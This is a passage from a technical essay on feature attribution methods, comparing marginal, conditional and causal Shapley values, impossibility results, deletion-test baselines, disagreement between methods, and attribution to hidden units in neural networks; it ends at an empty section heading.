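The condition about swapping features is relevant to a disagreement over symmetry. Suppose f = x + y, where x and y are independent and each is either 1 or 2. The probability of a 2 is p for x and q for y. At the input (2, 2), x gets credit of 1 − p and y gets 1 − q. Sundararajan and Najmi say that the unequal credit violates symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the value further from its mean contributes more to the difference from the average output. The reworded axiom allows the unequal credit, since swapping x and y changes the distribution whenever p ≠ q. The original axiom likewise applies only when the two features have the same baseline value.

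### Averaging only over matching cases

The conditional value function is the average output over the cases that have the same values as the input for the features in S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose a health model takes weight and body mass index (BMI) as inputs, and only weight is present. The marginal version fills in BMI from the whole population, while the conditional version fills it in from people of the same weight. Adding weight therefore changes the average output in the conditional version, even if the model uses only BMI.

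If the features are independent, those absent from S have the same distribution among the matching cases as in the whole data, so the two value functions are equal.

When features are correlated, the conditional version spreads credit among them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues use the linear model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal attributions are (1, 2, 3). If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional attributions are (1, 2 + ρ/2, 3 − ρ/2). As ρ approaches 1, the attributions for x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5.

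### Credit for a feature the model does not use

The conditional version can even credit a feature that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi's main example is the function f = y², which does not use x:

| Share of cases | x | y | f = y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Almost half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Almost half | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The input is (5, 5), and the average output is about 2.5, so there is a difference of 22.5 to divide. Since x is 5 only when y is 5, knowing either value is enough to predict the output:

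| Features present | Conditional value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| x | 25 | 2.5 |
| y | 25 | 25 |
| Both | 25 | 25 |

In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first gets the full 22.5, so each gets 11.25 on average. In the marginal version, y gets 22.5 and x gets nothing.

Shapley's theorem still holds despite this apparent violation of the dummy axiom, because its axioms apply to the value function v, not to the model f. The feature x is a dummy in f but not in v, because knowing x raises the value from 2.5 to 25.

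Demand monotonicity can fail for the same reason. Suppose f = 100x + y and the data consists of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal proportions. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers y's conditional credit from about 16 to about −8. This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1 in this data, so y = 0 is a sign of a high output.

Sundararajan and Najmi also give an example in which linearity seems to fail because the list of features changes. Using the same data, they credit y with 22.5 for y², treated as a function of y alone, and with 0 for x, treated as a function of x alone. For the sum y² + x, however, y gets 13.25. When both features are included throughout, y gets 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25. Linearity always holds for a fixed list of features, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The example shows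 that including an unused feature can change the credit given to the others.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added BMI to the list of features to explain, the conditional version gave it credit even though the model did not use it, and generally gave the other four features less credit than before. The marginal version gave BMI no credit.

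### Too few matching cases

The conditional version is also hard to estimate. If S contains a height of 5.879 feet, few people in the data will match it exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case, where each of the input's feature values is unique in the data. Any one feature then identifies the input, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference. Averaging over all orders therefore gives every feature equal credit, regardless of the model.

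Sundararajan and Najmi tested this estimate on a linear model of disease progression in 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of its ten features: BMI, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional method still gave non-zero credit to the other seven, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made the conditional method give all ten features equal credit. They also tried counting values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations as matches, but the attributions then depended on the width they chose.

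The equal credits come from the estimate, not from the definition of the conditional version, so a better estimate could avoid them. The y² example is more serious because its problem remains even when we know the distribution exactly.

Chen, Covert and colleagues review several better estimates. Aas and colleagues assume the features follow a particular distribution, such as the normal, which gives quick results but can introduce large errors if the assumption is wrong. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) proposes two more flexible methods. One trains a generative model to fill in the missing features, and the other trains a separate model to predict the original model's output from only some of the features. Chen, Covert and colleagues report that the second method is simpler to train and more accurate in practice. These estimates are all hard to check, because the true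 conditional averages are known only for simple artificial data.

### Inputs that never occur

The main argument for the conditional version is that the marginal version runs the model on combinations of values that don't occur in reality. For example, it might give a 25-year-old loan applicant another applicant's 40 years of employment. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* illustrates this with images that combine pixels from one handwritten digit with pixels from other images. The paper argues that such mixing is justified only if the features are independent.

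Training does little to determine a model's output on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both 0 in half the cases and both 1 in the rest. The models x₁ and 101x₁ − 100x₂ then give the same output in every case. At (1, 1), the marginal attributions are (0.5, 0) for the first model and (50.5, −50) for the second, although each model's output is only 0.5 above its average. The conditional attributions are (0.25, 0.25) for both models, because they depend only on the outputs for cases that occur.

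A second argument is that a correlated feature carries information about the output. In the earlier example of a lending model that uses postcode but not race, the conditional version can give credit to race. Chen, Janizek and colleagues see this as a way to detect indirect bias, but note that a simple correlation analysis can also reveal which features stand in for a protected one.

### Overwriting the model's inputs

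Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version by distinguishing a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the model. If a person gains weight, her BMI rises too, but if someone changes only the weight entered into the model, the BMI entry stays the same. They argue that attribution is about the second kind of change, because the inputs cause the model's output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world.

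If someone sets the inputs in S to fixed values, the other inputs keep their usual distribution, and the average output is the marginal value function. The marginal version therefore has a causal interpretation that doesn't require knowing how features such as weight and BMI affect each other.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function and used the marginal one only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal one is the right quantity, and that attempts to improve the approximation are therefore mistaken.

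On their view, the large credits for 101x₁ − 100x₂ are correct because the model would return −100 at (0, 1). An engineer who expects the data to change after deployment should know this. But the credits are less useful to someone who will only apply the model to cases where x₁ and x₂ are equal.

The 2019 paper's numerical evidence adds little to the argument. Janzing and colleagues compared both versions against the formula wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), using linear models on simulated data and smartphone sensor data, and found smaller errors for the marginal version. But for a linear model this formula is the marginal attribution, so using it as the standard assumes that the marginal version is right.

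### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional attributions are best in general. They recommend marginal attributions when the goal is to be "true to the model" and conditional ones when the goal is to be "true to the data", and they test each recommendation with an experiment.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their attributions and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is expected because in a linear model, a feature's marginal credit is the change in output from moving that feature away from its average. Still, the experiment shows that conditional attributions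 can point applicants to features that have little or no effect on the model's decision.

For the second, they used activity measurements for 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, then trained a Lasso regression to predict it. Lasso tends to pick only a few genes from a correlated group, so it can miss genes that matter. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did, because it also gave credit to genes correlated with the ones Lasso picked.

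Switching the model to elastic net, a type of regression that spreads weight across correlated features, gave much the same result with marginal attributions. Fitting the new model took seconds, while a key step in calculating the conditional attributions took six hours on a laptop. Researchers who want to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the attribution method.

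Calling conditional attributions "true to the data" also overstates what they show. They explain the model's output, so they describe the data well only if the model does. They credit genes that are merely correlated with the ones that matter, so a high credit doesn't show that a gene affects the response.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report the assumptions behind their attributions, which include the choice of value function.

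### Using causes instead of correlations

A third approach uses knowledge of how the features affect each other. In do-Shapley, the value of a set S is the average output if someone actually changed the features in S and let the consequences follow:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

In do-Shapley, the values of the present features are treated as set by intervention instead of merely observed. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. When only education is present, the marginal version ignores the effect of a degree on seniority. The conditional version includes that effect, but it also changes the distribution of ages, because people with degrees may differ in age from people without them. Do-Shapley lets education affect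 seniority but not age, since giving someone a degree doesn't change her age.

The example in which x₁ always equals x₂ shows how the three versions differ. Suppose x₁ causes x₂, and the input is (1, 1):

| Model | Marginal | Conditional | do-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) | (½, 0) |
| f = x₂ | (0, ½) | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) |

Under do-Shapley, a feature the model ignores can get credit if it affects a feature the model uses, but not merely because the two are correlated. Parafita and colleagues prove that a feature with no causal path to the output gets zero credit.

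The earlier *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also follows the effects of changing features, but it needs only a partial causal order, while do-Shapley requires the user to supply the full causal graph, which states which features affect which others. The original do-Shapley method also needed a separate formula for each set of features. Parafita and colleagues instead train one causal model on the data and use it to simulate every intervention. On simulated data where the true attributions were known, their more flexible causal models came close to them, while a linear one did worse.

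They also avoid some repeated calculations. If A affects the output only through B, then once B is set, setting A doesn't change the output. On small random graphs, this shortcut made the calculation about ten times as fast as evaluating every set from scratch, and twice as fast as only storing repeated results. With 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, it reduced the time only from 26 minutes to 21. The shortcut saves no time if every feature affects the output directly, as when all the features are inputs to the model.

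Chen, Covert and colleagues prefer the marginal and conditional versions in practice because the causal graph is unknown in the vast majority of applications. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to errors in the graph. If the user reversed the arrow in the example above, so that x₂ caused x₁, the attributions for f = x₁ would change from (½, 0) to (¼, ¼), even though the model and the data had not changed.

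## Do attributions that satisfy the axioms tell users what they want to know?

None of the axioms guarantees that an attribution predicts what would happen if a feature changed, but people often read attributions that way. They take positive credit for income to mean that a higher income would raise the score, and zero credit for a watermark on an X-ray to mean that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the watermark.

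The first reading can fail even for a linear model. In the earlier lending example, the refused applicant's income got a credit of −100 when the baseline was the average applicant, because she earned less than average. Earning more would still have raised her score. She can correct for this by dividing the credit by the difference between her income and the baseline, which gives 10 points per thousand. This correction doesn't work in general for nonlinear models.

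### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

Take three models with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | output rises |
| min(2x, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | no change |
| min(3x, 4 − x) | 0 | 2 | 2 | output falls |

With one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(2) − f(0), so every complete rule gives 2 in all three cases. Two models can also behave identically around the input and get different attributions. The model x + 5·max(0, 1 − x) equals x for all values above 1, but its output at the baseline is 5, so its attribution is −3 rather than 2.

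Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for any attribution to a feature and any behaviour of the output as that feature varies near the input, some model has both. They build such a model by keeping the chosen behaviour near the input and attaching a straight segment outside that region. The slope of the segment sets the output at the baseline, and therefore the attribution.

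The proof assumes that at least some of the baseline values lie outside the region the user is asking about, and that the class of models is rich enough to include these functions, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. It covers every method that satisfies completeness and a weak form of linearity. This weak form requires only that, in a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP qualify. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional version of SHAP to future work.

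Their main theorem follows directly. Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone which of two ways a model behaves near the input, for example whether its output rises or falls. Her chance of being right when it rises and her chance of being right when it falls, each for the least favourable model, can't add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing. The theorem limits what users can infer from attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity, as those from Integrated Gradients do. It doesn't show that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, which is how Sarpong and Commey's survey describes it.

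The failure comes from comparing the input with a distant baseline when the question is about nearby values. It doesn't depend on how a rule divides interactions between features, because the models in the proof have none. Leave-one-out gives these models the same attributions as Shapley values and fails in the same way. The gradient doesn't use a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to a feature, it always correctly indicates whether the output is sensitive to that feature.

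They also cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem doesn't strictly apply if a criterion can only be on or off, since it needs features with more than a few possible values, but the inference is still unsafe. In a trial with just two criteria, A and B, if dropping A improves the result by 1 when B applies and worsens it by 1 when B doesn't, the Shapley value of A is zero.

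### How often does this happen?

Because a worst-case theorem gives little information about typical models, Bilodeau and colleagues also study models of the form a·xⁿ − x at the input x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between ½ and 1, the attribution and the slope have different signs for at least a quarter of the models.

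The proof also works only if the baselines average zero, a condition missing from the statement. With n = 2 and baselines of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers, the signs differ for about 31% of models. With 0.8 as the only baseline, the stated condition still holds, but the signs differ for only about 2%, because this baseline is close to the input and on the same side of zero.

In their experiments, they trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of them tabular, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three made up of small images. For 20 test examples per data set, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. From these outputs they determined whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried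 to predict both answers from the attributions, using 40 different cut-off values.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Three local methods did much better on some tabular datasets: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to nearby points). On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues present the results as curves without summary scores, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

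Part of the poor result on the first question may come from the experiments' rule for reading attributions, which was that raising a feature would help whenever its credit was above the cut-off. This reading fails for the refused applicant. It could also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average as its baseline than with each feature's minimum. No feature is below its minimum, so in a linear model with the minimum as baseline, the sign of the credit always matches the sign of the weight. Dividing each credit by the feature's distance from the baseline might have given better predictions. The experiments are good evidence against the usual way of reading attributions, but weaker evidence that the numbers contain no useful information about nearby changes.

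### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state exactly what they want to know, then test it by running the model. For example, a user can find out whether a watermark matters by varying its pixels at random and checking whether the output changes. If there is a limit on how fast the output can change as the pixels change, a large change can't be confined to a tiny range of pixel values, so enough random trials will find it. The test also never gives a false positive.

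The number of model runs needed depends on how many features may have to change together. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such a change with five runs. For ten pixels varied together, they estimate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially as features are added.

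Running the model on changed inputs is clearly the better approach for many questions. An applicant who asks what an extra 5,000 of income would do needs only two runs of the model, not an attribution method. This approach helps less when the user doesn't yet know which features to ask about. An attribution can suggest features to test, although on this evidence SHAP and Integrated Gradients may suggest poor ones for questions about small changes.

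Schut and colleagues reply that completeness and linearity limit performance on some tasks but not all, and point to the good deletion scores of their own method, which satisfies both axioms. These scores are consistent with the theorem, which concerns changes that stop short of the baseline. Deletion resets features to a baseline, so it measures the kind of large change that these attributions describe. Schut and colleagues also agree that users should specify what they want an attribution to show and check whether a method's properties fit that purpose. They cite a 2020 study in which data scientists often misinterpreted attributions.

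### Does a Shapley value answer any question people ask?

Kumar and colleagues object more broadly that the problem Shapley solved doesn't match how people use his solution to explain models. They advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

The objection applies to the running example, where Baseline Shapley gives feature 1 a credit of ½ although switching that feature on raises the output by either 1 or 0. The credit is an average over two situations, and the user is in only one of them.

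Attributions can be defended as answers to contrastive questions, which people tend to ask, such as why the output is 1 rather than the 0 at the baseline. But the contrast explains only which total to divide between the features, and someone who asks why the output isn't 0 may be satisfied to hear that either feature would have been enough.

A better reply is that people sometimes need to divide a total. A firm that sets bonuses according to each department's part in a rise in profits has to give the departments numbers that add up to the whole rise. Fairness axioms suit this case because the division is itself the decision. The objection does seem right, though, when someone is debugging a model or advising an applicant.

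Interviews with practitioners give some support to Kumar and colleagues. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use attribution methods. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical information, 19 paid close attention to whether a feature's credit was positive or negative, and 18 paid close attention to the order of the top features. All but one thought the values from different methods weren't directly comparable. Completeness fixes the sum of the values, but it doesn't determine which features come first or which have positive credit.

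### Credit for logically irrelevant features

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by Huang and Marques-Silva, raises another objection, based on logic. It compares Shapley values with explanations in the form of rules. Each rule names a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and no feature can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one such rule and irrelevant otherwise.

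Suppose a delivery firm sets its price by two yes-or-no features:

| | Collects the parcel | Has it delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Member | 1 | 1 |
| Non-member | 0 | 4 |

A member who collects her parcel pays 1. Membership alone guarantees this price, so collecting is irrelevant. Suppose the four kinds of customer are equally common, so the average price is 1.5, and we fill in absent features from this data. Adding membership first lowers the average price from 1.5 to 1, and adding collecting then changes nothing. Adding collecting first lowers the average from 1.5 to 0.5, and adding membership then raises it to 1. Averaging the two orders gives membership, which guarantees her price, a credit of (−0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0, and gives collecting, which is irrelevant to it, a credit of (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5.

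Huang and Marques-Silva show that some classifiers have this fault, or milder ones in which an irrelevant feature merely ranks above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. They conclude that Shapley values will mislead people about which features affected a prediction.

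The credits in the delivery example are still correct answers to a different question. Collecting is not a dummy, because it changes the price for non-members. Learning that a customer collects her parcel lowers the expected price by 1, twice as much as learning that she is a member. The averages used to calculate the Shapley values show how each fact changes the expected price, but a user who wants to know what guaranteed the customer's price needs the rule.

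*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the fault arises because Shapley's formula counts every set of features, when some sets should not count in an explanation. But changing the value function can fix the fault while keeping every set and all of Shapley's axioms for games. Let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the delivery example, membership then gets 1 and collecting gets 0.

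This works in general. If adding a feature to a set makes the set guarantee the prediction, that feature must appear in some minimal rule, meaning one that would fail if any of its features were removed. An irrelevant feature appears in no such rule, so it never adds anything and the dummy axiom gives it zero credit. A relevant feature raises the value of at least one set from 0 to 1 and never lowers the value of any set, so its credit is positive. The misleading ranking therefore does not result from the axioms for games.

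The axioms for models are harder to defend. With the new value function, the credits no longer add up to a difference in price, and doubling every price leaves them unchanged, so completeness and linearity both fail for the model's output. Some failure of this kind is unavoidable. The price is 4 − 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 4x₁x₂, where x₁ is 1 for members, x₂ is 1 for customers who collect, and the baseline is (0, 0). Under completeness, dummy and linearity, the credit for collecting is −4 plus its share of the last term, which is worth 4. That credit is zero only if collecting gets all of the last term.

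If we swap the two features, collecting alone guarantees a price of 1. Membership is then irrelevant, and its total is zero only if it gets all of the same term. By linearity, a rule must divide this term the same way in both functions, so it must give an irrelevant feature a nonzero total in at least one of them. A user who wants attributions to respect logical relevance has to give up at least one of the three axioms. She also has to check whether a set of features guarantees the prediction for every possible input, which is much harder for a large network than for a table with four entries.

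### Deletion scores

If axioms can't identify the most useful attributions, experiments might. The usual experiment is the deletion test, which resets pixels to a baseline in order of attribution and adds up the outputs:

Deletion = f(x without the top pixel) + f(x without the top two) + … + f(x without any pixels)

A lower total is better. An insertion test instead starts from the baseline image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a fast rise is good.

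These tests use only the order of the features. In the running example, the outputs are 1 and then 0 in either order, so the deletion score is 1 for every attribution. For the cube (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley divide the credit differently, but both rank feature 1 first and get the same score. Deletion tests therefore can't show whether a rule should divide credit evenly or proportionally, unless the division changes the order.

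The tests also need their own baseline. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using one ResNet50 network. They tried 11 ways to remove a pixel, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffling. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the baseline, so a researcher could choose a baseline that favours a particular method. The rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer.

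The problem already exists in linear models. Take f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (2, 1), where the output is 7, and compare setting a feature to zero with adding random noise between 0 and 1 to it:

| Removed first | Outputs with zero | Average outputs with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, then 0 | 8.5, then 9 |
| Feature 2 | 6, then 0 | 7.5, then 9 |

If removing a feature means setting it to zero, removing feature 1 first gives the lowest total, but if it means adding noise, removing feature 2 first does. Picard and colleagues prove that with zero, the best order depends on each feature's weight times its value. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, gradient × input and occlusion all rank features by this product. With added noise, the best order depends only on the weights.

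They conclude that the plain gradient is then the best method, but their proof gets the direction backwards. This noise raises each feature by ½ on average, so the total is lowest when the features with the smallest weights come first, which makes the gradient's ranking the worst. Their broader point that the best order depends on the baseline still holds.

Insertion tests ranked the methods more consistently on the ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues don't trust those tests either. They measured how far each altered image was from the training images in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data, so the stable rankings may mainly reflect how the network handles such images. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but the resulting rankings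 also depended on the baseline.

### A better baseline for the test?

According to Picard and colleagues, a good baseline for testing should remove the information in the pixels without producing images unlike the training data. Among the standard baselines, those that removed more information also produced images less like the training data. Several also weren't neutral, because the network confidently assigned a class to an image made up only of the baseline.

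Filling the gaps with realistic content from a generative model can give a correct attribution a bad score. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an attribution correctly marks the snow. The generative model is likely to fill the gap with more snow, so the output hardly changes.

Picard and colleagues instead compute a baseline for each network. They search for an image that produces zeros in the network's next-to-last layer, so that the final scores depend only on fixed constants in the last layer. To keep the image fairly natural, they give it the same mix of coarse and fine detail as an average training image. This baseline removed information while staying closer to the training data than the standard baselines did.

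This test is better, but it doesn't show which attribution method is right. The constants in the last layer may still favour some classes, and the search may not find the best image. A method that used the same image as its baseline would probably have an advantage too, as Schut and colleagues found when the attribution and the test used the same baseline. The user still has to decide which kind of absence she cares about.

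Experiments work better when the answer to the question doesn't depend on the attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues could score predictions about the effects of small changes because they had measured those effects, but no measurement can show that ¾ is a fairer share than ½.

### How much do methods disagree?

Krishna and colleagues also measured how often the choice of method matters. They compared six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME. This is the comparison that Sarpong and Commey summarise with a single median correlation, but the results vary widely with the data and the pair of methods:

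- **Tables.** For a network that predicted whether a defendant would be rated at high risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite order (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants.
- **Text.** For a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
- **Images.** Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels, which is practically no relation. LIME and KernelSHAP, which rank whole regions, had a correlation of 0.90.

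On the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. For a linear model with a zero baseline, the first pair gives each feature's weight, and the second gives that weight times the feature's value. Much of the disagreement may therefore arise because the two pairs measure different things, in which case there is no need for experiments to determine which method is better.

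Agreement between methods does not show that an attribution is right. Two methods with the same unsuitable baseline may agree perfectly. *Order in the Court* (2021) found low agreement between methods, especially for transformer models, and argues that rank correlation can't measure quality unless the true ranking is known.

In practice, people resolve these conflicts informally. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers, who chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicts that involved it, and gradient × input in 7% of those that involved that method. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. One participant preferred Integrated Gradients to SmoothGrad as "more rigorous" because of "the paper and axioms". Of the 14 who had faced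 such conflicts in their own work, 7 relied on personal rules of thumb, 5 had no way to resolve them, and 2 suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

Rankings can also conflict when everyone uses the same method. If two features are almost interchangeable, two training runs may produce equally accurate models that rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, which here means ordering every pair of features. A bank that retrains its model every month could avoid the conflict by reporting such features as tied.

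## Which reference value and rule suit the units inside a network?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a trained network performs. They often attribute the output, or the value of a unit in a late layer, to units in earlier layers. This is the same attribution problem with the units' values (their activations) in place of the input features, and it also requires a baseline and a rule.

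The reference value and the rule are both harder to choose for hidden units than for input features. A black picture at least contains no object, but an activation of 0 may carry as much information as any other value. Input features such as income and age are separate quantities before anyone builds a model, whereas we can often describe a layer just as well by sums and differences of its units as by the units themselves.

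### Paths through a hidden layer

A hidden layer's baseline can be the activations it produces when the network runs on the input baseline. As the input moves in a straight line from that baseline to its actual value, the layer's activations change too. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) uses this in a measure called conductance, a path method with hidden units in place of input features. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) points out that the earlier layers turn the input's straight path into a curve through the hidden layer.

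Suppose one input x goes from 0 to 1, two hidden units compute h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and the output is h₁·h₂. As x increases, the hidden activations follow the curve h₂ = h₁², so conductance attributes ⅓ to h₁ and ⅔ to h₂. Integrating along a straight line between the same two sets of activations attributes ½ to each unit.

The curve can also double back, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* notes. Suppose instead that h₂ = x and h₁ = 4x(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Both h₁ and the output h₁·h₂ are 0 at both ends, but conductance gives h₁ a score of −⅔ and h₂ a score of ⅔. This violates non-decreasing positivity within the hidden layer. The paper takes such cases as a sign that non-monotone paths are useful, but it is hard to see why a unit should get credit for activity that occurred only at inputs between the baseline and the actual one.

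Conductance can still find units that matter. The same paper reports that zeroing the units with the highest average conductance in one convolutional layer of a ResNet-152 image classifier quickly destroyed the network's accuracy. In a fully connected layer near the output, the order in which units were zeroed made little difference.

### Changing the coordinates

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research makes a case for the straight line in hidden layers. The argument in Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, an online post, starts from completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, and adds one axiom:

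**Consistency under coordinate changes.** If we describe a layer in perpendicular coordinates chosen so that only the first one differs from the baseline, that coordinate gets all the credit

For example, suppose two units both go from 0 to 1. We could describe them instead by their sum s, which goes from 0 to 2, and their difference d, which is 0 at both ends. By the axiom, s should get all the credit.

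The post only sketches a proof that Integrated Gradients alone satisfies all five axioms. The sketch starts from Friedman's 2004 cost-sharing theorem, by which the only rules that satisfy the four standard axioms are those based on monotone paths and averages of them. For networks, this result also requires non-decreasing positivity, which the post does not list.

The sketch then needs a function for which every monotone path except the straight line gives some credit to a coordinate such as d. A linear function won't do, because each coordinate then gets its coefficient times its total change, whatever the path. Apollo Research therefore multiplies a linear function by a factor that shrinks on both sides of the straight line. For the two units, this amounts to

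F = s·e^(−z·d²), where z is a positive constant.

Since d is 0 at both ends, integrating by parts gives its credit along a path as ∫(1 − e^(−z·d²)) ds. On a monotone path, s rises whenever either unit moves, so this credit is positive if the path ever leaves the line d = 0. Baseline Shapley, which switches on one unit at a time, gives d a credit of about 0.51 out of a total change of 2 when z = 1.

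However, the sketch draws the path in the original coordinates and then calculates credit in the new ones. If we apply Baseline Shapley to s and d directly, only s differs from its baseline, so s gets all the credit and the axiom holds. Every monotone path method gives the same result, because a monotone path can't move a coordinate that starts and ends at the same value.

To exclude Baseline Shapley, the axiom must require a rule to use the same path whichever coordinates describe the layer. The proof is then very short. A monotone path is straight in a coordinate system where only one coordinate changes, so it must be straight in every coordinate system.

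This stronger axiom is reasonable where the coordinates are arbitrary. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, layers read from and add to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, and nothing in its design makes one set of coordinates special. But a ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the individual units are natural coordinates for the layer just after it.

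If every set of coordinates is allowed, the direction from the baseline to the activations gets all the credit, whatever the network computes. In the comments under the post, one of its authors accepts that attributions for a single input can't show which directions matter, and says that this requires looking at many inputs.

### Baselines that match from layer to layer

The post does not settle on a baseline, and its writers say they have no principled way to choose one. Zero and the average over the data both cause a mismatch between layers.

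A sigmoid unit outputs ½ when its input is 0. If the baseline is zero in every layer, the credits given to the previous layer add up to the unit's activation minus ½, but the unit differs from its own baseline by its full activation.

Suppose the reference value is the average, and a unit applies a ReLU to a number that is −1 or 1 equally often. The number averages 0, and ReLU(0) is 0, but the unit's output averages ½. When the number is 1, the credits given to the previous layer add up to 1, but the unit's output is only ½ above its average.

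Conductance avoids the mismatch by running one baseline input through the whole network, so each layer's baseline is what the previous layer's baseline produces. This still requires choosing an input baseline.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), the Apollo Research project for which the argument about coordinates was developed, folds the biases, the constants that a layer adds, into the layer's activations. A layer then returns zero when everything it receives is zero, which makes zero a consistent baseline for ReLU layers. Scaling all the activations by the same positive factor never switches a ReLU on or off, so the slopes are constant along the path. This saves computation because there is no need to integrate.

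The drawback is that Integrated Gradients then equals gradient × input for such a layer, and saturation can again be a problem. The running example can be written as c − ReLU(c − x₁ − x₂), where the bias c is 1. If c also has a baseline of 0, it is smaller than x₁ + x₂ all the way along the path to (3, 1), so the output always equals c. The bias gets a credit of 1 and both features get 0. Completeness holds, but all the credit goes to a term that is the same for every input. Keeping c at 1 in the baseline gives the features their usual credits of (¾, ¼).

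Bushnaq and colleagues first choose new coordinates for each layer and then use Integrated Gradients to measure how strongly the coordinates of neighbouring layers interact. In a small image classifier, the interactions were sparser than with principal components, a standard choice of coordinates. On two language models, GPT-2 small and the tiny Tinystories-1M, the new coordinates were not substantially better. These experiments mainly test the coordinates, so they provide little evidence about whether Integrated Gradients or its baseline was the right choice.

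### Is completeness worth having?

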